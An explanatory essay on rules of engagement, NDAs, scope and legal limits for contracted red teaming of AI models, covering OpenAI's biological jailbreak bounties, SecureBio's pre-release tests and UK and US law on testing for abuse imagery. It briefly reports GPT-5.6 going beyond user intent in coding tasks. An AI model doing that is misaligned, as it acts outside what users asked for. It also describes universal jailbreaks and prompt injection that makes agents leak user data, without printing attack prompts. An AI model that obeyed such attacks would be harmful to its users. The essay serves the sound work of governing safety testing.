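# Rules of engagement and the handling of hazardous outputs in contracted AI red teaming

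## Contracted red teaming and the documents that govern it

AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI system. People, sometimes helped by other AI systems, try to find harmful capabilities, outputs or weaknesses so that the developer learns of them before someone malicious does. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" representing the United States. Computer security adopted the name for exercises in which hired experts attack an organization as a real intruder would, and AI developers took it from there. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company used outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022.

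*What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an early exercise at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Over six months in 2023, the company spent more than 150 hours working with biosecurity experts. They first agreed on which threats mattered, what obstacles stop people from carrying them out, and which diagnostic tasks would show whether a model could remove those obstacles. The experts then probed the model at length. Anthropic taught them how to get round the model's refusals and gave them a separate, secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement used on its public products. A single alarming answer was weak evidence of danger, because a model has to give precise and reliable information across many subtasks before it adds much to anyone's ability to do harm. Anthropic then used the findings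 to develop tests it could repeat.

Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse of a model. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen prompts and answers), monitoring of use, and rules for accounts. A jailbreak is a prompt or method that gets a model to produce content its developer's safety policies forbid, and a universal jailbreak works repeatedly across many forbidden requests. Testers do not always need a jailbreak, because a developer can give them a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones, so that they can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. A hazardous output is a response that could help someone cause serious harm outside the test.

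The gravest hazard areas are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. In CBRN testing, testers check whether the model helps someone make or spread toxic agents or pathogens, disperse radioactive material, or build nuclear weapons or acquire the materials for them. Cyber testing covers finding flaws in software and using them to break in. Here the model may carry out the attack itself, whereas in the other areas it mostly supplies knowledge that a person would have to act on. Testers usually want to measure "uplift", which is how much further someone gets with the model than with a search engine or other existing tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such attempt, in which specialists tried their own end-to-end biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help an expert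 like themselves, compared with a novice.

### Who the testers are

A contracted tester is an outside person, firm or institute that does red teaming under an agreement with the developer. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 individual researchers and professionals, starting in August 2022, with backgrounds ranging from nuclear risk to education. It later set up a standing network whose members it pays for their time, and told applicants that as little as five hours a year would be valuable.

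Others are specialist organizations such as METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and SecureBio, which has a test of virology knowledge. OpenAI also works with two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some developers also run bounty programs, vetting applicants and paying those who defeat a particular safeguard. In its job advertisement *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI seeks someone to lead biosafety red teaming and help further develop its "bio bounty" programs.

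OpenAI uses "red teaming" more narrowly, for work that stress-tests specific safeguards, and classifies capability evaluations as "third party assessments". The distinction makes little difference to the paperwork, because members of the red teaming network and third-party assessors both sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and may encounter hazardous outputs.

Companies also have their own employees do much of the same probing. Microsoft had more than 20 of its specialists test the raw GPT-4 model and more than 50 test Bing Chat, which it built with that model. Employees face fewer barriers to access, but Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team will probably never recommend blocking a release, because of its conflict of interest. They add that outside testers may be more willing to recommend blocking a release but often have no power to enforce it.

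Uninvited testers, such as academics or hobbyists with an ordinary account, owe the developer no confidentiality beyond the terms of service. But they can test only the public product with its safeguards on, and they don't have permission to attack it. Contracted testers accept some limits on what they can disclose in return for more access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organizations early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and in several cases the model's written reasoning.

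### What penetration testers put in writing

Penetration testers break into a client's computers or premises by agreement. They take the same steps as an intruder but have the client's consent, which they want in writing because the break-in itself leaves no evidence of it. In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. Good intentions are no defense, according to Salesforce's *Plan Your Presentation Testing Engagement*, a company training page and not a legal authority. SANS's *SEC536*, a course page from a security training organization, offers a worksheet on the subject with the half-joking aim of keeping professional testers out of prison.

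The paper in question is the rules of engagement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a template for it in 2008, and most of what an AI tester needs to settle in advance has a counterpart there. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security* asks for:

- the systems that the testers may attack, by network address or some other identifier
- an "exclude list" of systems they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the client cannot risk losing
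- the techniques they may and may not use, in enough detail that, if they are going to crack passwords, the plan states how they will get hold of the password file
- criteria for halting the test, and a process for letting the testers back in
- named contacts on both sides, including the client's incident-response team
- rules for gathering, storing, transmitting and destroying what the testers find, since the findings would show an attacker the way in
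- signatures from the test team's leader and the client's senior management.

NIST also recommends a log of every action with its time, tool and command, partly so that testers can answer an accusation that they broke something. The plan should list the addresses from which they will work, and the client can then set its alarms to ignore that traffic. (The allow-listing of tester accounts at AI companies is a descendant of this.)

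An ordinary assessment plan contains much of the same information as the rules of engagement, but in NIST's account the rules also authorize acts that the organization's own policies normally prohibit. Testers may depart from the rules only with specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed them or whoever is in command. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a practitioners' guide, separates scope (what is tested) from rules of engagement (how it is tested). NIST puts both in one document, and treating scope as part of the rules is convenient in AI testing too.

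The protection an authorization letter gives testers depends on who signed it. In September 2019 Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, who worked for the security firm Coalfire Labs, broke into the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa, as the state's court system had hired them to do. Deputies arrived within minutes, looked at the authorization letter, called the state officials it listed and said they were satisfied. The testers then spent ten or twenty minutes telling them war stories, according to a SoylentNews repost of Ars Technica's coverage. When the sheriff arrived, he said that the courthouse was under his jurisdiction and that he had authorized nothing, and he arrested both men.

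The testers faced charges of third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) attributed the incident to a miscommunication between the court system and local law enforcement. State officials had never told the county about the test. The state's own document was also unclear, since it allowed lock-picking but also instructed the testers to "talk your way into areas".

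The lawsuit that followed ended only this year. Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, reports from the testers' side that the parties agreed on 21 January to settle for $600,000, with no confidentiality. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, take this as confirmation that their work was authorized all along. That claims a little too much, because a settlement is not a court's finding. But the state had plainly hired them, and the dispute was over whether its permission covered a county building.

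NIST's guide calls for written consent from the owner of any outside network the test will touch. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard points out that a client cannot give permission on behalf of its hosting or cloud providers, and that the individual tester is responsible for any law broken in the country where the servers are located. Likewise, an AI developer that invites an attack on its own model cannot consent on behalf of a website the model visits during the test, and it cannot waive the criminal law.

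### The four documents that bind an AI tester

A contracted AI red teamer works under a service contract, rules of engagement, an NDA and the developer's usage policy. A developer may combine two or three of these in one document, but they serve different purposes.

The service contract covers the work, the pay, the ownership of results and the liability if something goes wrong. NIST notes that lawyers may add indemnity or limitation-of-liability clauses, especially for intrusive tests. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements. Under them, the tester (the "Supplier") keeps, or gets back under license, the right to use its work for research and academic publication, provided the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's prior written approval. OpenAI offers testers money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results.

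The rules of engagement specify what the tester may try to get the model to produce and by which means. A penetration tester's template leaves gaps here because "the model" can vary in version and configuration. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center, recommends recording the model's version, the date of access, the system instructions where the tester knows them, the safeguards in force, the tools and memory available to the model, and the sampling settings, which control how much its answers vary. It also recommends that the parties agree in advance whether a tester who has confirmed a severe finding may keep exploring it or must preserve the evidence and wait. This seems to me the most useful recommendation, because a tester in the middle of a dangerous line of questioning is badly placed to make that decision alone.

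The NDA governs what the tester may tell anyone else. OpenAI's published terms define confidential information broadly to include unreleased models and their outputs, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI also warns prospective members of its network that projects may stay confidential indefinitely, though membership does not stop them from publishing their own research.

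The usage policy is public and applies to every account. It typically forbids requests for help with weapons and attempts to defeat safeguards, so a tester who does the job properly routinely violates it.

The rules of engagement can permit a request that the usage policy forbids. By NIST's logic, the rules of engagement then take precedence, because they exist to authorize what policy normally prohibits. This settles the question for the people who signed them, but an automated system can still flag the tester's account, and if nobody has exempted the account, the tester may lose it in the middle of the test.

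A conflict with the NDA is harder on the tester. If a jailbreak found on an unreleased model also works on a competitor's product, good security practice is to warn the competitor. But under terms like OpenAI's, the finding is confidential, and the tester needs written approval before disclosing it. Testers can also lose access to their evidence. NIST mentions organizations that bar outside assessors from accessing any assessment data after the final report is submitted. A tester with permission to publish would then have no data to check the text against.

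Commercial contracts often contain a clause that says which document prevails when two conflict. OpenAI's excerpts include no such clause, though the full agreements may. Without one, the testers and the client's contact can follow NIST's advice to meet and discuss any question about scope, and to require written permission for any departure from the rules.

### How far AI practice follows the model

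Feffer and colleagues found little consistency in AI red teaming in 2024. They compared six public exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. Organizations differed in whether they ran one round or many, and in whether they looked for specific national-security risks or "harmful" behavior in general. The teams consisted of selected experts, crowdworkers, or language models that attacked other models.

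Those choices affected the findings. Crowdworkers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stick with whatever easily produced harmful outputs, while two of the developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behavior. One developer released a full set of 38,961 attacks, while others held back details of national-security work because they considered them too sensitive. Testers found problems in every exercise, and no developer withheld its model as a result.

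Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming, when companies or regulators offer it as the answer to every risk, "verges on security theater". They could see only what companies had disclosed, so private practice may have been more orderly. They proposed a list of questions to settle before, during and after a test, such as which version to test, which threat to test for, what instructions to give the testers and who sees the report. Much of the list could serve as a first draft of rules of engagement.

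A year later, some of the same researchers argued in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming and should adopt its institutions. The paper draws on an earlier review that sorted 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming by the stages of work they reported. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and no cyber paper did. But none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, which is when a cyber team and its client write the rules. The review probably overstates how often paid AI testers start without agreed terms, because contracted tests under NDA seldom become papers.

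Sinha and colleagues divide the duties between the host (the organization whose system is being tested) and the red team. The host defines the scope, the threats of interest and the evidence it wants, grants reasonable legal protection to good-faith testers, and permits publication after a grace period. The red team uses its experience to help shape the rules, follows them, and reports what it finds through the agreed channel. Both sides also agree on who will warn other affected parties.

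Researchers have found that AI red teams often have no explicit accountability mechanisms. Both developers and researchers are at fault, because leading developers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith research and researchers often skip standard disclosure. For example, the people who discovered a method for extracting training data from models reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

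Opponents of merging AI red teaming with cyber red teaming think that AI differs in kind from other software, and that a borrowed structure will entrench the wrong practices while the field is still changing. They prefer separate disclosure centers and bounty programs. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. This is a good argument for testing whole systems, but a weaker one for applying cyber red teaming's rules to hazardous outputs. Sinha and colleagues themselves acknowledge that many AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, and that the harm may fall on the public, whereas cyber red teaming mainly concerns harm to the organization that ordered the test.

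Evidence is also harder to collect safely in AI red teaming than in penetration testing. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard tells testers to prove that they reached sensitive data without taking it, for instance with a screenshot of file permissions. In AI red teaming, unless the test uses a harmless substitute, somebody has to obtain the model's answer to a dangerous question, and somebody qualified has to read it, before anyone can tell whether it would work.

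## What testers are authorized to elicit

A contracted tester is authorized to elicit an output if the developer has agreed in writing beforehand that this tester may try to get that kind of output from that model by that method. The agreement overrides the developer's usage policy, but not the law.

Authorization covers what testers try to elicit, because they control only the prompts. A model can refuse a permitted question or give an alarming answer to a mild one. The rules of engagement must therefore include instructions for handling answers testers didn't ask for, as well as a list of permitted and forbidden outputs.

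Testers may ask only what their agreement covers, even if the model would answer other questions. A biologist who receives a model without safeguards could question it about cyberattacks, but an agreement that covers only biology doesn't allow that. The conditions for a reward are separate from these limits. Under the terms of OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), a team that needed several jailbreak prompts to complete the whole challenge could win $10,000 instead of $25,000, but it broke no rule by using them. Attacking a different model was outside the program's scope.

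### Five dimensions of scope

Scope has five dimensions: the model and product surface, the hazard area, the depth of detail, the technique and the stopping point. A developer can change each one independently, and any change alters the tester's job.

The surface is the version of the model plus the product and safeguards around it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much test results can depend on it. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of one model. Some had the full production safeguards, one had the separate biological classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" variant had no biological safeguards. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone get around the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. The variants with production safeguards refused every request. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused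 only 2.1% of requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused everything in that configuration. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. If the agreement had covered only the production version, SecureBio would have recorded a perfect score and missed that nearly all the refusals depended on the classifiers.

The hazard area is the kind of harm that the tester may look for, and small changes in its wording can affect what is in scope. OpenAI's 2025 bounties used "bio/chem" questions, while its April 2026 terms mention only "bio" questions. A tester who came across help with chemical weapons could treat it as part of the job in 2025, but that is less clear under the 2026 terms. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each area a starting hypothesis: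 "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" This is especially necessary for a broad label like "natural sciences", which could cover both weapons and mistakes that would hurt someone relying on the model in a laboratory.

Depth of detail is how much of a dangerous answer the tester may elicit. A tester checking whether a model refuses needs to see only whether it starts to answer. SecureBio's refusal benchmark, for instance, records whether a model declines hazardous biology questions and still answers harmless ones. An expert judging the quality of an answer needs to see much more of it. Permission to test refusals therefore doesn't obviously include permission to elicit a complete protocol, and an agreement should specify which it permits.

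Technique covers how testers may attack the model, including whether they may write programs that send prompts in bulk, use other AI models as attackers, or spread an attack over a long conversation. Bulk testing is practical with access to the model's programming interface, while a chat window mostly limits testers to working by hand. OpenAI allows itself a wide range of techniques. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks and describes tests in which the attacker probes, adapts and escalates over many turns.

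The stopping point can be a date, a result or an event. SecureBio had access from 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The early report left OpenAI time to change the model. A result can also end the test, as when the tester has answers to every question in a set. The hardest kind to write is an event, such as an unexpectedly severe answer, because the tester has to recognize it on the spot. (With a model that carries out actions by itself, the tester may not be quick enough, and the limits have to work without one.)

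### Fixed questions: OpenAI's bio bug bounty

In the narrowest form of scope, the developer writes the forbidden questions and testers look for ways to get them answered. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, asked for one universal jailbreaking prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions "from a clean chat without prompting moderation". Only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's desktop coding tool, was in scope.

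Each condition narrows what counts as a win. Using a single prompt for all five questions shows that the method is reusable, whereas an attacker who needs a new prompt for each question would work more slowly. A clean chat is a new conversation with no earlier messages, so a winning prompt should also work for anyone else who pastes it in. Wearing the model down over a long conversation reveals a real weakness, but OpenAI isn't paying for that kind here. The tester must also avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation checks on conversations. A prompt that works in ChatGPT but fails in Codex Desktop doesn't qualify.

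OpenAI invites people from a list of trusted biological red-teamers and reviews applications from others. For GPT-5 it asked applicants for their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan, and it welcomed experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. By July 2026 the form asked for name, affiliation and experience. Successful applicants need an existing ChatGPT account and sign an NDA that covers prompts, answers and findings. OpenAI doesn't publish its standard for accepting people, so outsiders can't tell how strict the vetting is.

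The program began with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. Applications opened on 17 July 2025 and testing started on 29 July. Testing of GPT-5 started on 16 September. Applications for the GPT-5.5 bounty ran from 23 April to 22 June 2026, and OpenAI accepted testers in batches.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Testers could also earn the higher reward on GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on 27 July. After that, no program covered attempts on GPT-5.5.

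| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of applications or announcement | 17 July 2025 | 25 August 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| Challenge | ten bio/chem questions | ten bio/chem questions | five bio questions | "predefined biosafety challenge" |
| Moderation condition in the public notice | no | yes | yes | no |
| Top reward | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000, then $50,000 | $50,000 |
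| Award for clearing every question with several prompts | $10,000 | $10,000 | at OpenAI's discretion | at OpenAI's discretion |

The July 2026 notice is vaguer than earlier ones. It doesn't specify the number of questions or the product, or mention moderation. Accepted testers presumably learn the details on the private platform, but the public can no longer tell exactly what a failure to win would show about the model.

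At the end of October 2026, the notice from OpenAI (2026) still named only GPT-5.6, although GPT-6 Astra had been out since September. Astra may be in scope anyway, because OpenAI had promised to tell its researchers about later changes directly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites internal and external jailbreak testing of Astra, among other evidence, for its claim that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship GPT-5.6 model.

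A fixed set of questions has practical advantages for hazardous work. The developer knows in advance roughly what dangerous text the test can produce, and can check the answers against ones it already has. Someone who is good at jailbreaks but knows no biology can take part, because other people have written the questions. However, a winning prompt shows only that the safeguards failed on those questions, and it is little evidence of whether a malicious person could do anything with the answers. Even if nobody wins, the model may still answer a question outside the set without any jailbreak.

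### Exploration by experts and by generalists

In expert exploration, specialists choose their own questions within a named hazard area. SecureBio's virologists questioned the GPT-6.2 Astra variants by hand to test the models' knowledge of dual-use biology (work that can serve both medicine and weapons) and their willingness to answer high-risk questions. OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the models, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. Unlike a fixed question set, this approach lets a specialist follow up when an innocent-looking answer supplies something an attacker would lack.

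But the findings depend on who the specialist is and what they happen to try, which makes it hard to compare models. SecureBio therefore combined manual work with fixed benchmarks. On its Virology Capabilities Test, an early variant with classifiers disabled scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. Those scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure what the model knows, not what a member of the public could get from it.

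Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of the UK AI Security Institute's attempts. The institute tested it without the guardrails that OpenAI puts on the public version. Removing them is a sensible way to measure capability, but it makes the results a poor guide to whether the public version would carry out the same attacks.

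In open-ended exploration, testers choose even the hazard area. They get broad instructions and are free to try the model as they like. Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI often uses this approach to discover new risks. Red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice without being asked. A list of forbidden questions would probably not have caught this. With the image generator DALL·E 3, open-ended work uncovered weaknesses around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI then built automated tests for some of them.

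Open-ended instructions are the weakest form of authorization. A tester told to "explore freely" can't tell whether that includes looking for biological weapons protocols, and a generalist who assumes it does may produce text that no one on the project is qualified to judge. A developer that wants open-ended exploration would do better to exclude the most dangerous areas by name and leave those to specialists under a separate agreement.

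### How OpenAI designs a campaign

Ahmad and colleagues describe a red-teaming campaign as a sequence of decisions. OpenAI identifies the open questions about the model and the threats that matter, then picks testers to suit. It decides which versions of the model they will use, gives them an interface with instructions, and afterwards turns their findings into repeatable evaluations. OpenAI's own staff wrote this account of the company's process, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI intended in 2024 than of how closely every campaign followed the plan.

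Internal teams usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early test results and know where to expect new abilities. Outside testers can then refine or expand the list. OpenAI chooses different testers for different products. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model could act autonomously or seek power. For DALL·E 3, experience with misinformation and bias in images mattered more. The paper also recommends choosing testers who vary in profession, education, age, gender, location and language.

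It sets out four levels of access:

- An early model without safeguards can reveal what abilities are emerging. It may be awkward to use, however, and can understate what the finished model will do.
- A model with some safeguards lets testers try its refusals, along with abilities that it gained in later training.
- A pre-release model with both model-level and system-level safeguards is closer to the real product, but may still lack the monitoring and account enforcement that ordinary users will face.
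- The released product has all of these, but by then the public has it too.

Each level misses something, so a single round of access can't answer every question about a model. Findings from an early version can also go out of date before OpenAI acts on them.

Instructions cover the model's known abilities and limits, its safeguards, how to use the interface, which risks have priority and how to write up results. For structured tests, OpenAI may also specify the domains and threat models. The interface influences what testers try. A chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling screen leads testers through set tasks. Some of OpenAI's platforms show several answers to the same prompt side by side. The paper's list of what instructions might contain does not include how deep to go or when to stop, but the list is only illustrative.

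OpenAI tells testers to record the prompts and answers, the category of harm, a risk rating and their reasons for the rating. After the campaign, staff decide whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the example violates it. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. OpenAI thus expects testers to find examples that existing policies don't cover.

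The paper acknowledges that red teaming is expensive and that a result may not hold once the model changes. People who spend their days thinking like attackers and reading harmful material can suffer psychological harm, so the paper recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Early access gives testers with their own research or business interests an unfair advantage. The work also creates information hazards, which are risks from spreading true information. A jailbreak becomes more dangerous as more people learn of it, so the paper calls for strict control over access and for responsible disclosure.

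The paper also predicts that, as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is and more effort to elicit a dangerous one. It expresses hope that automated red teaming will free human testers for the most valuable cases. But automation helps more with producing attacks than with judging answers at the edge of expert knowledge, unless the automatic grader is as good as the expert.

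### The public safety bounty

OpenAI also accepts safety reports from people it hasn't chosen, but mostly excludes jailbreaks. In March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but aren't conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that someone else's AI agent will read, so that the agent leaks the user's data or does something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The program also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account restrictions.

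OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope, such as making a model use rude language or repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. It refers researchers to its private campaigns for certain kinds of harm, including biological risk. OpenAI decides case by case whether to make exceptions for flaws that could lead directly to user harm and that it can fix with discrete steps.

The emphasis on discrete fixes goes back to OpenAI's earlier rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounties for companies. Those rules excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that model safety problems are not individual bugs that engineers can fix directly, and often need substantial research. This is fair, but it applies equally to the biological jailbreaks that OpenAI now pays for. OpenAI seems to pay for those, even when they have no quick fix, because the potential harm is more severe.

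OpenAI's security bounty covers ordinary software vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional critical flaw can earn a base reward of up to $100,000, and bonuses can raise the total to $172,000. Other critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, less than the $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak. OpenAI's largest rewards are therefore for software flaws, but it doesn't always value them more highly than jailbreaks.

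### Cases that the terms leave open

A tester who asks a permitted question may get an answer much more dangerous than the question called for. The tester has broken no rule, but a further question about the new material would be a separate attempt, and the original permission may not cover it. In the GPT-5.5 bounty, the NDA covers every answer the model gives, requested or not, so the tester at least knows that the material is confidential. The public terms don't specify whether the tester may continue. Under NIST's rule for penetration testers, any departure needs specific permission, which suggests that the tester should stop, preserve the record and ask.

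It would be a mistake to ignore an answer because nobody asked for it. Nobody asked GPT-4o to imitate users' voices either, but testers found that it did, and OpenAI developed safeguards and tests in response. Unrequested behavior may also become more common. OpenAI found that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

A tester may also find something outside the assigned hazard area. For example, a universal jailbreak for biology questions has a good chance of working for cyberattacks too, but trying it there would be a new test in an area that the agreement doesn't cover. A confirmed finding would get more attention than a suspicion, but the tester can report the suspicion without proving it, because the developer can run the same prompt internally on any subject. If the answer matters to the tester's own work, the developer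 can extend the scope in writing.

The tester then needs somewhere to send the report. OpenAI says it may move submissions between its public safety and security bounties, but its announcement doesn't mention transfers to or from the private biological program. The public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks apart from its exception, so a participant with a serious cyber jailbreak might have no program that clearly accepts it. Testers in a commissioned campaign are less likely to have this problem, since Ahmad and colleagues expect them to widen the areas of testing. Rules of engagement could solve it for all testers by requiring them to report whatever they come across, while limiting what they may pursue.

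Partial answers are harder to deal with. A model may describe an approach in general terms and leave out the step that decides whether it would work. A tester can find out whether the model can supply that step only by asking a follow-up question, and if it can, the tester will have elicited the complete dangerous answer. In the bounty, OpenAI may grant a smaller award for a partial result, so a tester has some reason to submit it as it stands. In expert exploration, developers hire experts mainly to ask such follow-ups, and a ban on them would leave the developer with answers that nobody could rate.

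SecureBio faced a version of this problem in its DNA-screening test. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio judged that the swap could reduce the direct risk, but that the help might still apply to a dangerous sequence. It also had evidence of ability from the railfree variant, which had scored 69.8% on the same test. A tester with access to both models can measure knowledge on the unrestricted one and willingness on the restricted one, and so has less need to push any single conversation to its end.

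Testers who can access only the public product don't have that option. Their agreement could allow follow-up questions that check whether the model understands what it has already said, but require the developer's approval before any question that would supply a missing step.

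## Outputs the law forbids, and tests that use substitutes

A developer can waive its own usage policy for a tester, but it cannot excuse a crime, because criminal law protects the public and not just the company. An image that is illegal to make is still illegal when a tester makes it at a developer's request, and the developer may be liable for asking.

Some statutes forbid making or keeping the material at all, while others restrict only sharing it, sometimes only with a particular intent. Both sides therefore need to know which acts the law restricts before they test an area that criminal law covers.

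| Material | Making | Holding | Sharing | Exemption for authorized testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse images of children (UK, US) | crime | crime | crime | UK: ministers have the power to create one; US: no federal one |
| Classified nuclear weapons data (US) | may count as classified from the moment it exists | crime to acquire it with intent to harm the country | crime with harmful intent, or reason to expect harm | only a government clearance |
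| Export-controlled technical data (US) | not restricted in itself | not restricted in itself | needs a license if the recipient is a foreign national | none; licenses case by case |
| Instructions for explosives and weapons of mass destruction (US) | not restricted in itself | not restricted in itself | crime if the sharer intends or knows of a violent use | none, but good-faith testers lack the intent |
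| Information useful to terrorists (UK) | crime to record it | crime | crime with intent to encourage or assist terrorism, or recklessness about it | none by name; "reasonable excuse" is a defense |

### Sexual abuse images of children

British law has covered computer-made child abuse images since 1994, when Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that look like photographs, however they were made. Obviously artificial images may fall under a separate offense from 2009. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* quotes a criminal lawyer, Daniel Jackson, who sees a grey area between the two offenses for images that are highly realistic but still recognizably synthetic. A tester can't know beforehand which kind a model will produce. English courts have also held that "making" an image includes causing it to exist on a computer, so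 entering the prompt could count as making the image.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material, so they can't check whether their safeguards work. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), goes further and says that creating or possessing the material is illegal "in all contexts". That is a little too strong, since the law has defenses for criminal investigations and for the intelligence agencies, but a red-teaming firm can't rely on any of them.

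Mithani (2025) reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the United States had no federal protection for companies or researchers who do adversarial testing. Arkansas law has an exception for such testing, but it doesn't protect anyone from federal charges. Federal law has a narrow defense for someone who possesses fewer than three images of child sexual abuse and promptly destroys them or reports them to the authorities. This might help a tester who receives such an image by accident, but it wouldn't help a company that sets out to produce them.

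### The UK's scheme for authorized testers

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a defense for people they authorize to test technology. Testers could investigate whether a system was built or adapted to make prohibited material, or whether an ordinary system can be used to make it. The defense could cover making, holding and sharing both realistic and obviously artificial images, so an authorized tester wouldn't have to guess which offense applied. It could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, but the list of offenses includes no weapons or terrorism offenses.

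The power took effect on 29 June 2026, two months after the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* passed, under the Act's commencement rules. Until ministers draft regulations, both Houses of Parliament approve them, and the government then authorizes the tester, a developer in Britain that runs such a test takes the same legal risk as before.

The UK government expects the candidates for authorization to include AI developers and charities. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and helps remove abuse images online. AISI expects ministers to authorize only "a small number of organisations", and plans to work with the Home Office and outside experts on conditions meant to prevent leaks, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing.

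Authorization would resemble rules of engagement with the state as a party. Ministers could attach conditions, change or withdraw them, and charge fees to recover their costs. They could also make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. The government's memorandum justifies this by the sensitivity of the material and the seriousness of the underlying offenses. Ministers would choose the testers and set their conditions without a vote in Parliament, so that they could issue or revise authorizations quickly.

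The same Act creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce abuse images. The offense was not yet in force in late August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) explains that ministers could let suitable organizations possess such a model to study what it can do. It also states that the offense is aimed at people who optimize models for abuse, not ordinary developers.

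Authorized testing wouldn't prevent all misuse. AISI points out that offenders will keep misusing models after release, especially ones they can download and run on their own computers. Testing can reveal weak safeguards to a developer, but it can't stop someone from removing a model's safeguards later.

### Proposals in the United States

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor that would let companies test their models for this ability without fear of prosecution. She also discusses weaker options in Mithani's article. The Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research. The president could issue an executive order, or companies could negotiate with the department one by one. But a later administration can withdraw a letter or an order, and separate deals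 are impractical for a large number of companies.

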